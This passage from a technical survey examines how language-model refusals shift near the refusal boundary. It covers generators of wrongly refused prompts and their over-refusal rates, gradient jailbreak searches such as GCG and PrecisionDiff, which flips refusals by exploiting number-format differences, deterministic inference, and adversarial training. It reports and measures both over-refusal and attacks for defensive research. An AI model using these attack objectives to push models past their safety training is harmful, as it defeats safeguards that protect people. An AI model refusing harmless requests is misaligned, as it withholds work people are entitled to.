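Asking a model whether it would refuse takes even less compute, but it is least accurate near the refusal boundary, where accuracy matters most. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) measured how well four models predicted their own refusals, using a sensitivity score on which 0 means guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 1.78 on clearly safe requests but only 0.51 on requests that leaned safe. Under the usual assumptions for this score, if the model would refuse one of two prompts, it could identify which one about 90% of the time at 1.78 and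 about 64% of the time at 0.51.

### Automatic generators

Programs can produce borderline requests much faster than people can. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFuzz*, adapted fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs and looks for failures. Their system repeats three steps:

1. It picks harmless prompts that some model has refused, favoring the topics and prompts that have worked best so far but also trying neglected ones.
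2. A language model rewrites them, for instance by adding an alarming word or moving the request to another setting. It also revises its own rewriting instructions in light of the results.
3. The target model replies, and a judge model trained on people's labels scores the result.

The score is

r = (p<sub>over</sub> − p<sub>toxic</sub> + 1) / 2,

where p<sub>over</sub> is the estimated probability that the target refused for safety reasons and p<sub>toxic</sub> is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. A prompt with values of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.9, while a harmful prompt that the model rightly refuses, with 0.9 and 0.9, scores only 0.5. ORFuzz mostly works from replies, but it also uses the probabilities that the target gives to different reasons for its refusal.

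In a test with 450 generated prompts per model, an average of 6.98% were harmless but refused, ranging from 1.33% for Phi-3.5 to 16.00% for Llama-3.1-8B. The figure was 1.91% for the rewriting method behind OR-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 1,855 generated prompts, which ten models refused 63.56% of the time on average. This rate is high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that at least three of five models had already refused, and those five are among the ten. If the five replied the same way again, the selection alone would make their average refusal rate at least 60%.

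Whether these refusals are mistakes depends on who judges the prompts. In the ORFuzz study, twenty volunteers judged about half of a sample from OR-Bench's hard set to be harmful. In another study, three language researchers rated about 93% of OR-Bench prompts safe. The two groups may have seen different parts of OR-Bench, but the gap is wide enough that some of the refusals in the table above are probably defensible.

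That other study is by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, whose search uses the target's token probabilities. GPT-4o rewrites a prompt in several ways, checks that each version is still harmless, and combines parts of the best ones. The search then samples K replies y<sub>k</sub> to each version x and computes

F(x) = (1/K) Σ [ log p(refusal | y<sub>k</sub>) + (λ/T<sub>k</sub>) log p(y<sub>k</sub> | x) ],

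where T<sub>k</sub> is the length of a reply in tokens and λ is a constant. The first term is high when a classifier recognizes the reply as a refusal. The second is high when the target model was confident in what it wrote.

The search therefore looks for confident refusals and tends to move away from near-ties. It is good at finding mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B, the model it searched on, refused 65% of the resulting 582 prompts, compared with at most 14% of those in eight other collections. To find near-boundary prompts, one could keep the procedure but minimize |s(x)|, the size of the margin. One could also skip the search, compute the margin for every prompt in an existing collection, and keep the prompts with the smallest |s(x)|. Both methods need token probabilities, which not every company provides.

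A tester with access to a model's weights can select prompts by their internal representation. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) plotted the final activations of several models and found that wrongly refused prompts often lay between the harmful and harmless groups. They then computed a direction from harmful prompts toward wrongly refused ones. For each harmless rewrite of a harmful prompt, they measured how closely the change in activations followed that direction. The 100 closest matches for each of 12 topics in each of seven languages make up MORBench, a set of 8,400 prompts.

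The measure doesn't account for how far the activations moved. A rewrite that barely crosses the boundary can get the same score as one that goes far past it, so Pan and colleagues' method narrows the set of candidate prompts but doesn't identify the ones closest to the boundary.

### Gradient search over tokens

The methods described so far try changes and observe the model's response. With access to the model's weights, a search can also estimate in advance which changes will help. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 alongside AdvBench, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model complies.

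The search starts with a target opening for the reply, such as one that agrees to help, and computes how unlikely the model is to produce it. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement at each position in the string would change that number. The search uses these estimates only to shortlist candidate strings. It then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the best one, and repeats the process from that string.

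A search that turns a refusal into compliance has to cross the boundary between them. If each step replaces one token, the last prompt the model refuses and the first one it complies with differ by a single token. The search then moves away from the boundary, because its objective rewards stronger compliance. It also tends to produce strings that no ordinary user would type.

Researchers have also used gradients to search for harmless prompts that models refuse. PHTest, one of the collections in Jordan's study, contains prompts from such a search.

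### PrecisionDiff

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, changed the objective to keep the search near the boundary. Their system, PrecisionDiff, runs two copies of a model with the same weights in different number formats. It looks for an ending to a harmful request that makes one copy refuse and the other comply. Earlier, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, studied the small differences between software libraries that do the same matrix calculations. They constructed inputs, called Chimera examples, whose predicted label depends on the library.

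For a comparison of BF16 with FP16, PrecisionDiff minimizes

L(f<sub>FP16</sub>(x), y<sub>harm</sub>) + λ L(f<sub>BF16</sub>(x), y<sub>safe</sub>).

x is the request with its added ending, y<sub>harm</sub> is an opening that complies, and y<sub>safe</sub> is one that refuses. L is the negative logarithm of the probability a copy assigns to an opening, so it is small when the opening is likely. The constant λ is 1, which weights both parts equally.

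Because the copies are nearly identical, neither part of the sum can be made very small without making the other large. If the copies were exactly identical and gave the complying opening a probability of 0.99, the refusing opening could have a probability of at most 0.01, and the sum would be at least 4.6. The lowest possible sum, about 1.39, occurs when each opening has a probability of 0.5. Minimizing the sum therefore leads toward prompts where the two openings are almost equally likely, and there the small differences between BF16 and FP16 can determine whether the model complies or refuses.

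At each step, PrecisionDiff adds the gradients from both copies and averages them with those from earlier steps to keep the search steady. It shortlists 256 tokens for each position, tries 512 endings and keeps the one with the lowest sum. Both copies then reply under greedy decoding, and a program checks the first sentence of each reply for stock refusal phrases. The request counts as a success if, at any step, the program finds one only in the reference copy's reply. The search runs for up to 500 steps.

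Wang and colleagues tested 50 requests from AdvBench. The table shows the percentage of requests for which they found a prompt that the model refused in the first format and, by this check, answered in the second. INT16 and INT8 are 16-bit and 8-bit integer formats.

| Model | BF16, then FP16 | BF16, then INT16 | INT16, then INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 78.0% | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.0% | 64.0% | 98.0% |
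| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94.0% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 83.4% | 99.5% |

One of the paper's five models, Llama-3-8B, appears only in a separate test with random sampling. When both copies used the same format, their outputs were identical to the last bit. This is strong evidence that the difference in format caused the differing outputs in the main test.

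Wang and colleagues also compared PrecisionDiff with other searches, this time with a limit of 200 steps.

| Search, BF16 against FP16 | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing | 8% | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| Ordinary gradient search | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

Ordinary gradient search does fairly well on Vicuna, probably because it crosses the boundary between refusal and compliance and sometimes lands where the formats disagree. PrecisionDiff needs more computing power, taking 9.97 seconds per step on two GPUs for Guanaco-7B, compared with 5.31 seconds on one GPU for the ordinary search. A successful PrecisionDiff search on Vicuna-7B averages 45 steps, which would take about seven and a half minutes at 9.97 seconds per step.

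### What an 84% success rate means

The 84.0% is the share of requests for which a search found at least one suitable ending, not the chance that a change of format flips a refusal. Wang and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that a change of format alone can get more than two-thirds of harmful requests past Llama-2's safety training. Each of those requests also carried an ending that the search had built to produce this result.

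The random search better indicates how rare such prompts are. With up to 200 steps for each of 50 requests, it succeeded on one request for Vicuna-7B and none for Llama-2-7B. For coarser formats, PrecisionDiff succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests when it compared INT16 with INT8, whereas storing the KV cache in 8 bits flipped at most 2.7% of refusals for the six models in the earlier table. The two experiments quantized different things, but the results differ mainly because PrecisionDiff searched for flips, while the KV cache experiment counted them on prompts as written.

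The results also don't show that BF16 is safer than FP16. In a 200-step test in both directions, the search found prompts that were refused in BF16 but answered in FP16 for 62% to 92% of requests, depending on the model. It found prompts with the reverse behavior for 52% to 72% of requests, and these prompts were slightly more common for Llama-2-7B. An operator who switched formats to avoid one set of prompts would be exposed to another.

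Wang and colleagues suggest that 4-bit training made Guanaco more robust, but their results don't support this. They say that Guanaco had the lowest attack success rates, but in their main table Llama-2-7B had lower rates in all three comparisons.

The check on the replies is a bigger weakness. A reply without a stock refusal phrase in its first sentence may still be a refusal in other words, or it may be nonsense, which the unusual endings make more likely. With up to 500 checks per request, even a rare scoring error can produce a false success, as in the Best-of-N tests. This kind of check can also be badly wrong about newer models. In Jordan's data, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It put Claude Opus 5's rate at 7.0%, while the judges found 11.5%, because that model words its refusals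 more conversationally.

All the models are also old and open. PrecisionDiff needs the weights, so outsiders can't run it on closed models. It assumes that the opening of the reply determines whether the model refuses, an assumption that is weaker for models that reason first. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in all four models it tested, the outcome varied much less once the reasoning text was fixed, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. PrecisionDiff would need a different target for such models.

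### Where the two copies diverge

Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network where the difference between formats grows. They ran the prompts PrecisionDiff had found through both copies and recorded the output of every component as each copy computed the first token of its reply, before the two texts could diverge.

For each component i, they averaged the absolute differences between the two copies' numbers, giving μ<sub>i</sub>. They then calculated the relative divergence lift,

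RL<sub>i</sub> = (μ<sub>i</sub> − M<sub>i</sub>) / (M<sub>i</sub> + ε),

where M<sub>i</sub> is the largest average difference in any earlier component and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the largest difference so far is 0.010 and the next component's is 0.015, the lift is 0.5. A negative lift means that the component added no new maximum. Wang and colleagues call the top 5% of components critical.

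In the four models analyzed, the peaks came at the first layer, the parts of the early attention layers that compute queries and keys, and the final normalization and output layers. The researchers suggest running these parts at higher precision and the rest at lower precision, but did not test whether this prevents the flips.

It might not. A rule that selects the top 5% will always select something, even if no component stands out. The formula also favors the start of the network, where M<sub>i</sub> is close to zero and almost any difference produces a large lift. And because μ<sub>i</sub> is an absolute difference, it tends to be larger for components that handle larger numbers.

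The analysis also doesn't compare the prompts that PrecisionDiff finds with prompts that both copies refuse. In Du and colleagues' math tests, rounding errors built up about equally whether or not the replies differed. If refusals work the same way, these components amplify rounding errors for every prompt, and PrecisionDiff's prompts are unusual only in having such small margins.

### Using the cases that a search finds

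A prompt that has flipped once can become a regression test, which developers rerun after every change to check that an old fault has not returned. The test record should include the number format, chip, software version and batch size, because a prompt near the boundary may get a different reply under other conditions. The test should also specify the correct reply. If it only checks that two number formats agree, a model that complies with a harmful request in both will pass.

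Such tests become less useful over time because retraining moves the boundary. An old prompt may end up far from it, while other prompts end up close to it. Developers therefore need to search again on each new model, as well as rerun the saved prompts. Heverin recommends testing a neighborhood of variants around each prompt, which also makes it harder for a model to pass by learning one exact wording.

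The same cases, paired with the right responses, can serve as training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on an existing set of safety examples plus 3,000 harmless prompts they had generated with helpful answers. Training on the safety examples alone raised the model's refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions from 10% to 55%. With the harmless prompts added, the rate was 7%, and the model still refused 99% of AdvBench requests. On JailbreakV, a set of jailbreaks, it refused 74%, compared with 81% after training on the safety examples alone and 60% before fine-tuning. Adding the harmless prompts therefore prevented most of the new over-refusal but left the model somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks than training on the safety examples alone.

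A model trained this way needs testing on unseen prompts from both sides of the boundary. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) does this with 1,539 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,539 related ones that it should answer, and reports the two refusal rates separately. A combined score could hide that a model improved on one side by getting worse on the other.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no such prompts. Random search, fuzzing and the genetic algorithm all scored 0% on Llama-2-7B, and a tester who tried only those three might have concluded that its refusals never depend on the number format. PrecisionDiff, tested on the same number of requests, succeeded on 68%. The step limit also matters, since Guanaco-7B's rate was 62% in the 200-step test and 78% in the 500-step test. A report of an unsuccessful search should at least include the method, the number of steps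 and how well the same search does on a model known to have such prompts.

Statistical forecasts can partly make up for this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted output, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of prompts a model receives in use. The forecasts worked even for behaviors that never appeared in the tests, but a method that assumed a different shape for the distribution greatly underestimated how often such behaviors would occur. The forecasts apply only to prompts that resemble the test set, so they can't rule out prompts that someone with the weights might find by gradient search.

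## Making the arithmetic repeatable

A prompt with a margin close to zero may get a refusal when the server is quiet and a harmful reply when it is busy, because the batch size affects how the server rounds its calculations. An operator can prevent this by making the server add numbers in the same order every time. Other methods check each reply against a repeatable calculation, or make rounding errors so small that they rarely change the reply.

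### Adding in a fixed order

Batch-invariant code computes exactly the same numbers for a request whatever the size of its batch. Most steps in a model handle each number separately and need no change. Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations that add up many numbers, and worked out how to keep the order of addition the same in each.

**Normalization** rescales a token's activations by their overall size, so it adds up their squares. The batch-invariant version always computes each token's sum on a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch takes little time anyway.

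Matrix multiplication produces a table of sums, which the software divides into square tiles, one per core. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, and a large GPU has more than 100 cores. Ordinary code would split each sum among several cores, and for small batches it may also switch to a different chip instruction. Either can change the order of addition. The batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch and leaves the spare cores idle.

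**Attention** is the hardest of the three, because its sums grow longer with the text. Suppose the model is processing the 1,000th token of a conversation. Its output is a weighted sum of 1,000 stored values, and giving the whole sum to one core could be slow. Ordinary code therefore splits it into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, such as four pieces of 250 or two of 500. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead:

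1. The software first stores the new token's key and value in the cache, so that all 1,000 entries form one list. Some ordinary code handles cached and new entries separately, which changes the grouping. In blocks of 32, for example, 80 cached and 48 new entries fill five blocks separately but only four together.
2. It cuts the list after every 256 entries, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232.
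3. It adds up each piece in a fixed order.
4. It combines the four subtotals in a fixed order.

The additions are the same whether a quiet server gives the pieces to four cores or a busy one gives them all to one core. Always using four pieces would not be enough, because the cuts would move with the amount of text being processed, falling every 250 entries in a list of 1,000 and every 300 in a list of 1,200.

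Long prompts need one more precaution, because servers process them in chunks. LMSYS describes two 6,000-token prompts and a chunk limit of 8,192 tokens. An ordinary server fills the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the attention pieces are 2,048 tokens long, the second prompt is cut inside a piece, and where the cut falls depends on someone else's prompt. In its deterministic mode, SGLang stops after 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

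### The cost in speed

Thinking Machines Lab timed how long a one-GPU server running Qwen3-8B took to generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, which better attention code reduced to 42.

SGLang reduced the slowdown further, partly by sending the GPU many operations in a single command. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35% across the two faster of its three attention programs. In 50 trials per test, ordinary SGLang produced as many as 18 different replies to the same prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one.

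In the more recent *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang's deterministic mode with Llama-3.1-8B. It processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary mode. LMSYS reports extra time rather than lost speed, so the table converts all the results to extra time.

| Batch-invariant version | Test | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short replies | 112% |
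| Thinking Machines Lab, better attention code | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short replies | 62% |
| SGLang, tested by LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, 256 requests | 24% to 55% |
| SGLang, tested by Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 requests | 32% to 56% |

Users of a busy server notice the difference more, because requests queue up. At 12 requests per second, the median request took 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode and 2.15 seconds in ordinary mode. At 18 per second, the medians were 10.6 seconds in deterministic mode and 2.84 seconds in ordinary mode.

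Some of this slowdown comes from code that isn't fully optimized. Gond and colleagues found that the lab's matrix multiplication code reached at most 194 trillion operations per second on their GPU, compared with 527 trillion for the standard library. The lab had measured a loss of only about 20%. Its code doesn't use some features of newer chips, so better code could probably recover part of the difference while still adding numbers in the same order for every batch.

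vLLM has its own batch-invariant mode, which operators turn on with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation at first limited it to NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200 chips. By mid-2026, vLLM also listed older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel.

The setting does not guarantee repeatable arithmetic on every system. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested vLLM's initial code on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on the machines used, although it did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. Later, the developer monishver11 described in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* a vLLM test that sometimes failed on L4 GPUs with the setting on but passed on other hardware. Operators therefore need to test their own setup at several batch sizes and prompt lengths. They should compare logits as well as replies, because most rounding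 differences don't change any words.

### LLM-42: check and repair

Batch-invariant code slows every request in a batch, even if only one of them needs a repeatable reply. When Gond and colleagues added one such request to ten ordinary ones, SGLang produced a total of 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 in ordinary mode.

Their alternative, LLM-42, lets ordinary code write the reply and checks it afterward. This is practical because rounding seldom changes a token. When they ran the same requests alone and in changing batches, hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference. The method works as follows:

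1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other requests, which makes the first token of the reply repeatable.
2. Ordinary code writes the next few tokens in whatever batch is convenient.
3. The same model then processes those tokens again, all at once, in a group of fixed size. If there are too few tokens, the software adds dummy ones. Most GPU code uses the same order of addition whenever the input has the same size, so this check gives the same numbers every time.
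4. The software keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and discards the rest. Writing resumes from there.
5. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the check, since the originals contain rounding errors that could affect later tokens.

The user sees a token only after it has passed the check. Checking more tokens at a time leads to more rewriting, because the server discards everything after a mismatch. It had to rewrite 6.8% of its output when it checked 32 tokens at a time, and 46.4% when it checked 256. But small checks use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together.

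When one of 11 requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary speed. When every request had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. The tests cover only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the tasks that need repeatability and expect most other traffic to run without it. This saves computing time, but a near-boundary prompt that the model always refuses in the repeatable mode used for audits may still get a harmful reply in the ordinary mode that the public uses.

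### LayerCast: smaller errors

Yuan and colleagues reduce the size of rounding errors instead of fixing the order of addition. Running a model entirely in FP32 would do this, but they estimate that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before using it, so that all multiplications and additions are done in FP32. The conversion is exact because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number.

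LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. If full FP32 needs twice the memory of BF16, LayerCast needs about 1.3 times as much as BF16. It still uses the slower FP32 arithmetic.

The tests of LayerCast used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with three batch sizes and two or four A100 GPUs. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between settings, compared with over 90% in BF16. Accuracy on the AIME problems was 43.3% in all six settings, whereas in BF16 it ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. These tests don't show how well LayerCast works across different types of chip.

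FP32 makes changed tokens rarer because its steps are 65,536 times finer than those of BF16, so rounding can change a token only when the top two scores are much closer. Scores that close still occur in long replies. On a set of hard programming problems, 24.4% of the same model's replies differed somewhere across 12 settings in FP32, while all of them differed in BF16. The first difference came after an average of about 5,800 tokens in FP32 and 44 in BF16.

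A rough calculation gives a similar result. In the batching tests by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 0.19% of tokens changed in FP16, and the typical error was about 870 times smaller in FP32. If near-ties between the two most likely tokens become rarer in proportion to the gap between them, about 0.0002% of tokens would change in FP32. That rate is negligible for the opening of a refusal, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would have about a 2% chance of changing.

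The estimate applies to ordinary prompts, but someone could search for prompts with closer ties. Islam and colleagues constructed a tie in FP32 where changes of 10<sup>−10</sup> switched the top token. Batch-invariant code handles such a case better because it repeats the same rounding errors however close the tie is.

### What can still vary

Batch-invariant code repeats its results only on the same chip with the same software. A different chip or a new version of the software may add numbers in a different order.

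Repeatability can also depend on the number of GPUs. LMSYS reports that SGLang's deterministic mode works when one or two GPUs share a model, but larger groups need further changes. Adding subtotals from two GPUs gives the same result in either order, but the sum of four can depend on which ones the system adds first. When it was released in September 2025, the mode also did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

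Above temperature 0, the program also has to repeat its random choices. SGLang does this by choosing the token with the highest value of

z<sub>i</sub>/T + g<sub>i</sub>, with g<sub>i</sub> = −ln(−ln u<sub>i</sub>).

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The software computes u<sub>i</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, from a seed the user supplies. Over many seeds, this rule picks each token with its usual softmax probability, but the same seed and logits always produce the same token.

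People who use a model through a company's service control few of these conditions. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that a provider may replace the model without changing its name. They also note that OpenAI offers a seed setting and a code that identifies the system's configuration, but promises only "mostly consistent" replies.

### Repeatable and still unsafe

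Suppose a harmful request has an exact margin of 0.002, and rounding shifts it by up to 0.005 either way. On an ordinary server, the model will refuse at some batch sizes and comply at others. Batch-invariant code makes the same rounding error every time, so the model always refuses if that error is +0.003 and always complies if it is −0.003, which makes the margin −0.001.

There is no reason to expect the fixed error to favor refusal, so the share of harmful replies across many such prompts should stay about the same even if the number of flips falls to zero, as it did in Study D.

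Fixed arithmetic also gives little protection against edited prompts, because each variant has its own margin. A Best-of-N attack, which tries many variants of a prompt, would work almost as well as before. Someone who resends one exact prompt at temperature 0 would no longer get a new chance each time, but a prompt that worked once would work for everyone on the same system.

### The case against deterministic inference

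Joshi and colleagues argue that the default goal should be stable frequencies over many replies, and stable meaning when the wording varies, rather than identical replies. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and testing only one reveals little about the others. The greedy reply may be harmless even if some of the others are harmful.

Their safety results compare one greedy reply with eight random ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy reply was harmful for 6% of the attack prompts, while at least one random reply was harmful for 32%. The figures were 3% and 28% for a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model, and 60% and 75% for Phi-2.

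This compares decoding methods, so it doesn't test batch-invariant code, which works with either. It also gives random sampling eight chances to fail and greedy decoding only one. A result of 32% over eight tries is compatible with a rate as low as 4.7% for a single random reply, slightly below the greedy rate. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that for many models the rate was near zero with one random reply and rose with more replies. It also says the table's results come from "our simulations", so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

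The advice to test several random replies is still sound, and the earlier results from Larsen and from Howard and colleagues support it. Testers can follow it while keeping the arithmetic repeatable. They can run each prompt with eight recorded seeds, measure how often the model complies, and later reproduce any of the eight replies exactly.

Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is essential for regression tests and investigating past failures. Suppose a user reports a harmful reply. On an ordinary server, developers may send the same prompt, get a refusal, and not know whether the report was wrong or the batch was different. With repeatable arithmetic and a record of the original conditions, they can reproduce the reply and find the token where the model began to comply. They can then change one thing at a time to see what restores the refusal.

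Joshi and colleagues warn that exact repetition also helps attackers, because a successful prompt then works more reliably. The added risk is probably small, since most successful Best-of-N prompts already gave consistent results at temperature 0.

Even when developers can reproduce a failure, they need to check that a repair has increased the prompt's margin, which is its distance from the boundary between refusal and compliance. Retraining moves that boundary, so a prompt near it may be refused again by luck.

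## Training refusals to hold under perturbation

To make refusals steadier, developers have to retrain the model so that harmful prompts lie further from the boundary between refusing and complying. Making the arithmetic repeatable does not move those prompts. The methods in this section differ mainly in whether they perturb the numbers inside the model, the start of the reply, or the wording of the prompt during training. Their developers designed them to resist jailbreaks, so the evidence on typos and rounding noise is mostly indirect.

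### The min-max objective

Adversarial training began with image classifiers. Its objective is

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x,y)∈D</sub> [ max<sub>δ∈T(x)</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights of the model f<sub>θ</sub>, and D is a set of training examples, each with an input x and a correct output y. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct output a low probability, and E averages over the examples. T(x) is the set of allowed perturbations δ, usually all those of length at most ε. The inner step searches this set for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation, and training alternates between the two steps.

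The worst small change of length ε lowers the margin s(x) by about ε‖∇s(x)‖. For the hypothetical prompt from the first section, with a margin of 2 and a gradient of size 40, a change of length 0.1 could lower the margin to −2. Training could prevent this flip by raising the margin above 4, reducing the gradient's size below 20, or doing some of each.

A perturbation radius makes sense for images because changing every pixel slightly doesn't change what an image shows. Text has no comparable measure, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, and rewriting a whole paragraph can preserve its intent.

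The inner search is also much harder for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible strings of 20 tokens, and a search can't move gradually from one token to the next. R2D2, an adversarial training method introduced with HarmBench, uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) for this search. Building one training attack takes 2,570 passes through the model.

### Perturbing the token vectors

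Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search over tokens by perturbing the vectors that represent them. Starting from a harmful request x, they repeat the step

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(h | x + δ)),

where h is a harmful reply and α is the step size. Each step makes the harmful reply more likely, and δ has to stay within the radius. Ten steps take 20 passes. The weights then change to reduce

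−log p(r | x + δ) + log p(h | x + δ),

which makes the refusal r more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

A model trained only on this loss could learn to refuse everything. One version of the method, CAT, therefore adds seven ordinary conversations for every harmful example. The other, CAPO, uses none. Its loss resembles direct preference optimization and keeps the model close to its original version. By the researchers' count, a whole training run with R2D2 needs about 299 times as many passes as one with CAPO, and CAT needs fewer than CAPO.

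The radius was between 5% and 30% of the average length of a token vector. This is far less than the typical distance between unrelated tokens, so the allowed region usually contains no other token. *MixAT* (2025) also notes that such perturbations generally don't correspond to any real text. It was therefore unclear whether the training would help against prompts that people can type.

It did, though unevenly. The table covers three of the five models, tested on 40 HarmBench requests. In a PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. The harmless requests were simple, such as asking for a story. MT-Bench rates conversation quality out of 10.

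| Model | Training | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25.0% | 40.0% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 7.53 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 70.0% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 5.76 |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5.0% | 15.0% | 100.0% | 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100.0% | 4.58 |
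| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100.0% | 5.81 |

The perturbations caused the improvement in resistance to GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning without them, GCG's success changed by no more than one request in 40. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to vector attacks and its resistance to GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four models.

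Over-refusal ranged from none to severe. Phi-3-Mini refused 35% of the harmless requests after CAT, and the R2D2 model refused 57.5%. The researchers had phrased these requests as commands, like the harmful ones in the training data, and found that this grammar affected whether the R2D2 model refused. The model refused a blunt request for a story but answered the same request when it opened politely.

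The researchers also reworded the 40 HarmBench requests politely, since this is a small change that leaves them just as harmful. The success rate fell from 42.5% to 15% for Mistral-7B with CAT and from 25% to 0% for Phi-3-Mini with CAPO. For Gemma-2B with CAPO, it rose from 5% to 10%, a difference of two requests. The researchers warn that the classifier scored some harmful replies as safe.

GCG and PAIR adjust their prompts to the model under attack. Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the simple adaptive attack, using its published commands without redesigning it around the new defense. Its success rate against Phi-3-Mini fell from 100% to 0% with either version of the training. When they removed the limit on the radius, attacks on the token vectors broke every model. The training had therefore moved the boundary further away without preventing someone with the weights from crossing it.

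MixAT, a later extension of the method, adds some attacks made of real text to the training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports in its review of the field that MixAT improves on CAT and CAPO at a similar running time. The review also describes a 2025 finding by Fu and others that training against adversarial suffixes of one length protects against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length.

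*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain why perturbing vectors during training protects against attacks made of real text. Its theory covers simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, so it offers only a loose account of how chat models refuse. The paper also uses the theory to design an extra loss term and tests it on six language models against six attacks.

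### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as a function f that turns the prompt x into activations at some layer, followed by a function g that turns those activations into a reply. Training adds the perturbation δ to the activations, so the model computes g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x + δ)).

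The search takes gradient steps and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds the allowed radius. In the targeted version, each training prompt comes with a harmless and a harmful reply, and the method also uses a separate set of benign examples. Developers don't need to know which prompts make the model fail. Many different jailbreaks could produce similar activations, so one perturbation may stand in for many texts.

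This method's perturbations resemble rounding error more closely than those of the other methods in this section, because both occur in the model's internal layers. But the training searches for the most damaging direction, while rounding errors are not chosen to cause damage.

### Recovering after a bad start

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the opening tokens of a response, which suggests a different remedy, training the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. The model could then still refuse after a flip at the first token.

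Qi and colleagues build training examples for this. They take a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, cut the answer off after a random number of tokens k, and train the model to continue with the refusal. The loss is

−log p(r | x, h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>k</sub>).

This doesn't necessarily change the margin at the first token. Suppose noise changes the opening of 1% of refusals, and the model recovers in 80% of those cases. Then 0.2% of refusals would end in harmful replies, even though the opening is as unstable as before. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies in this section measured recovery from accidental flips.

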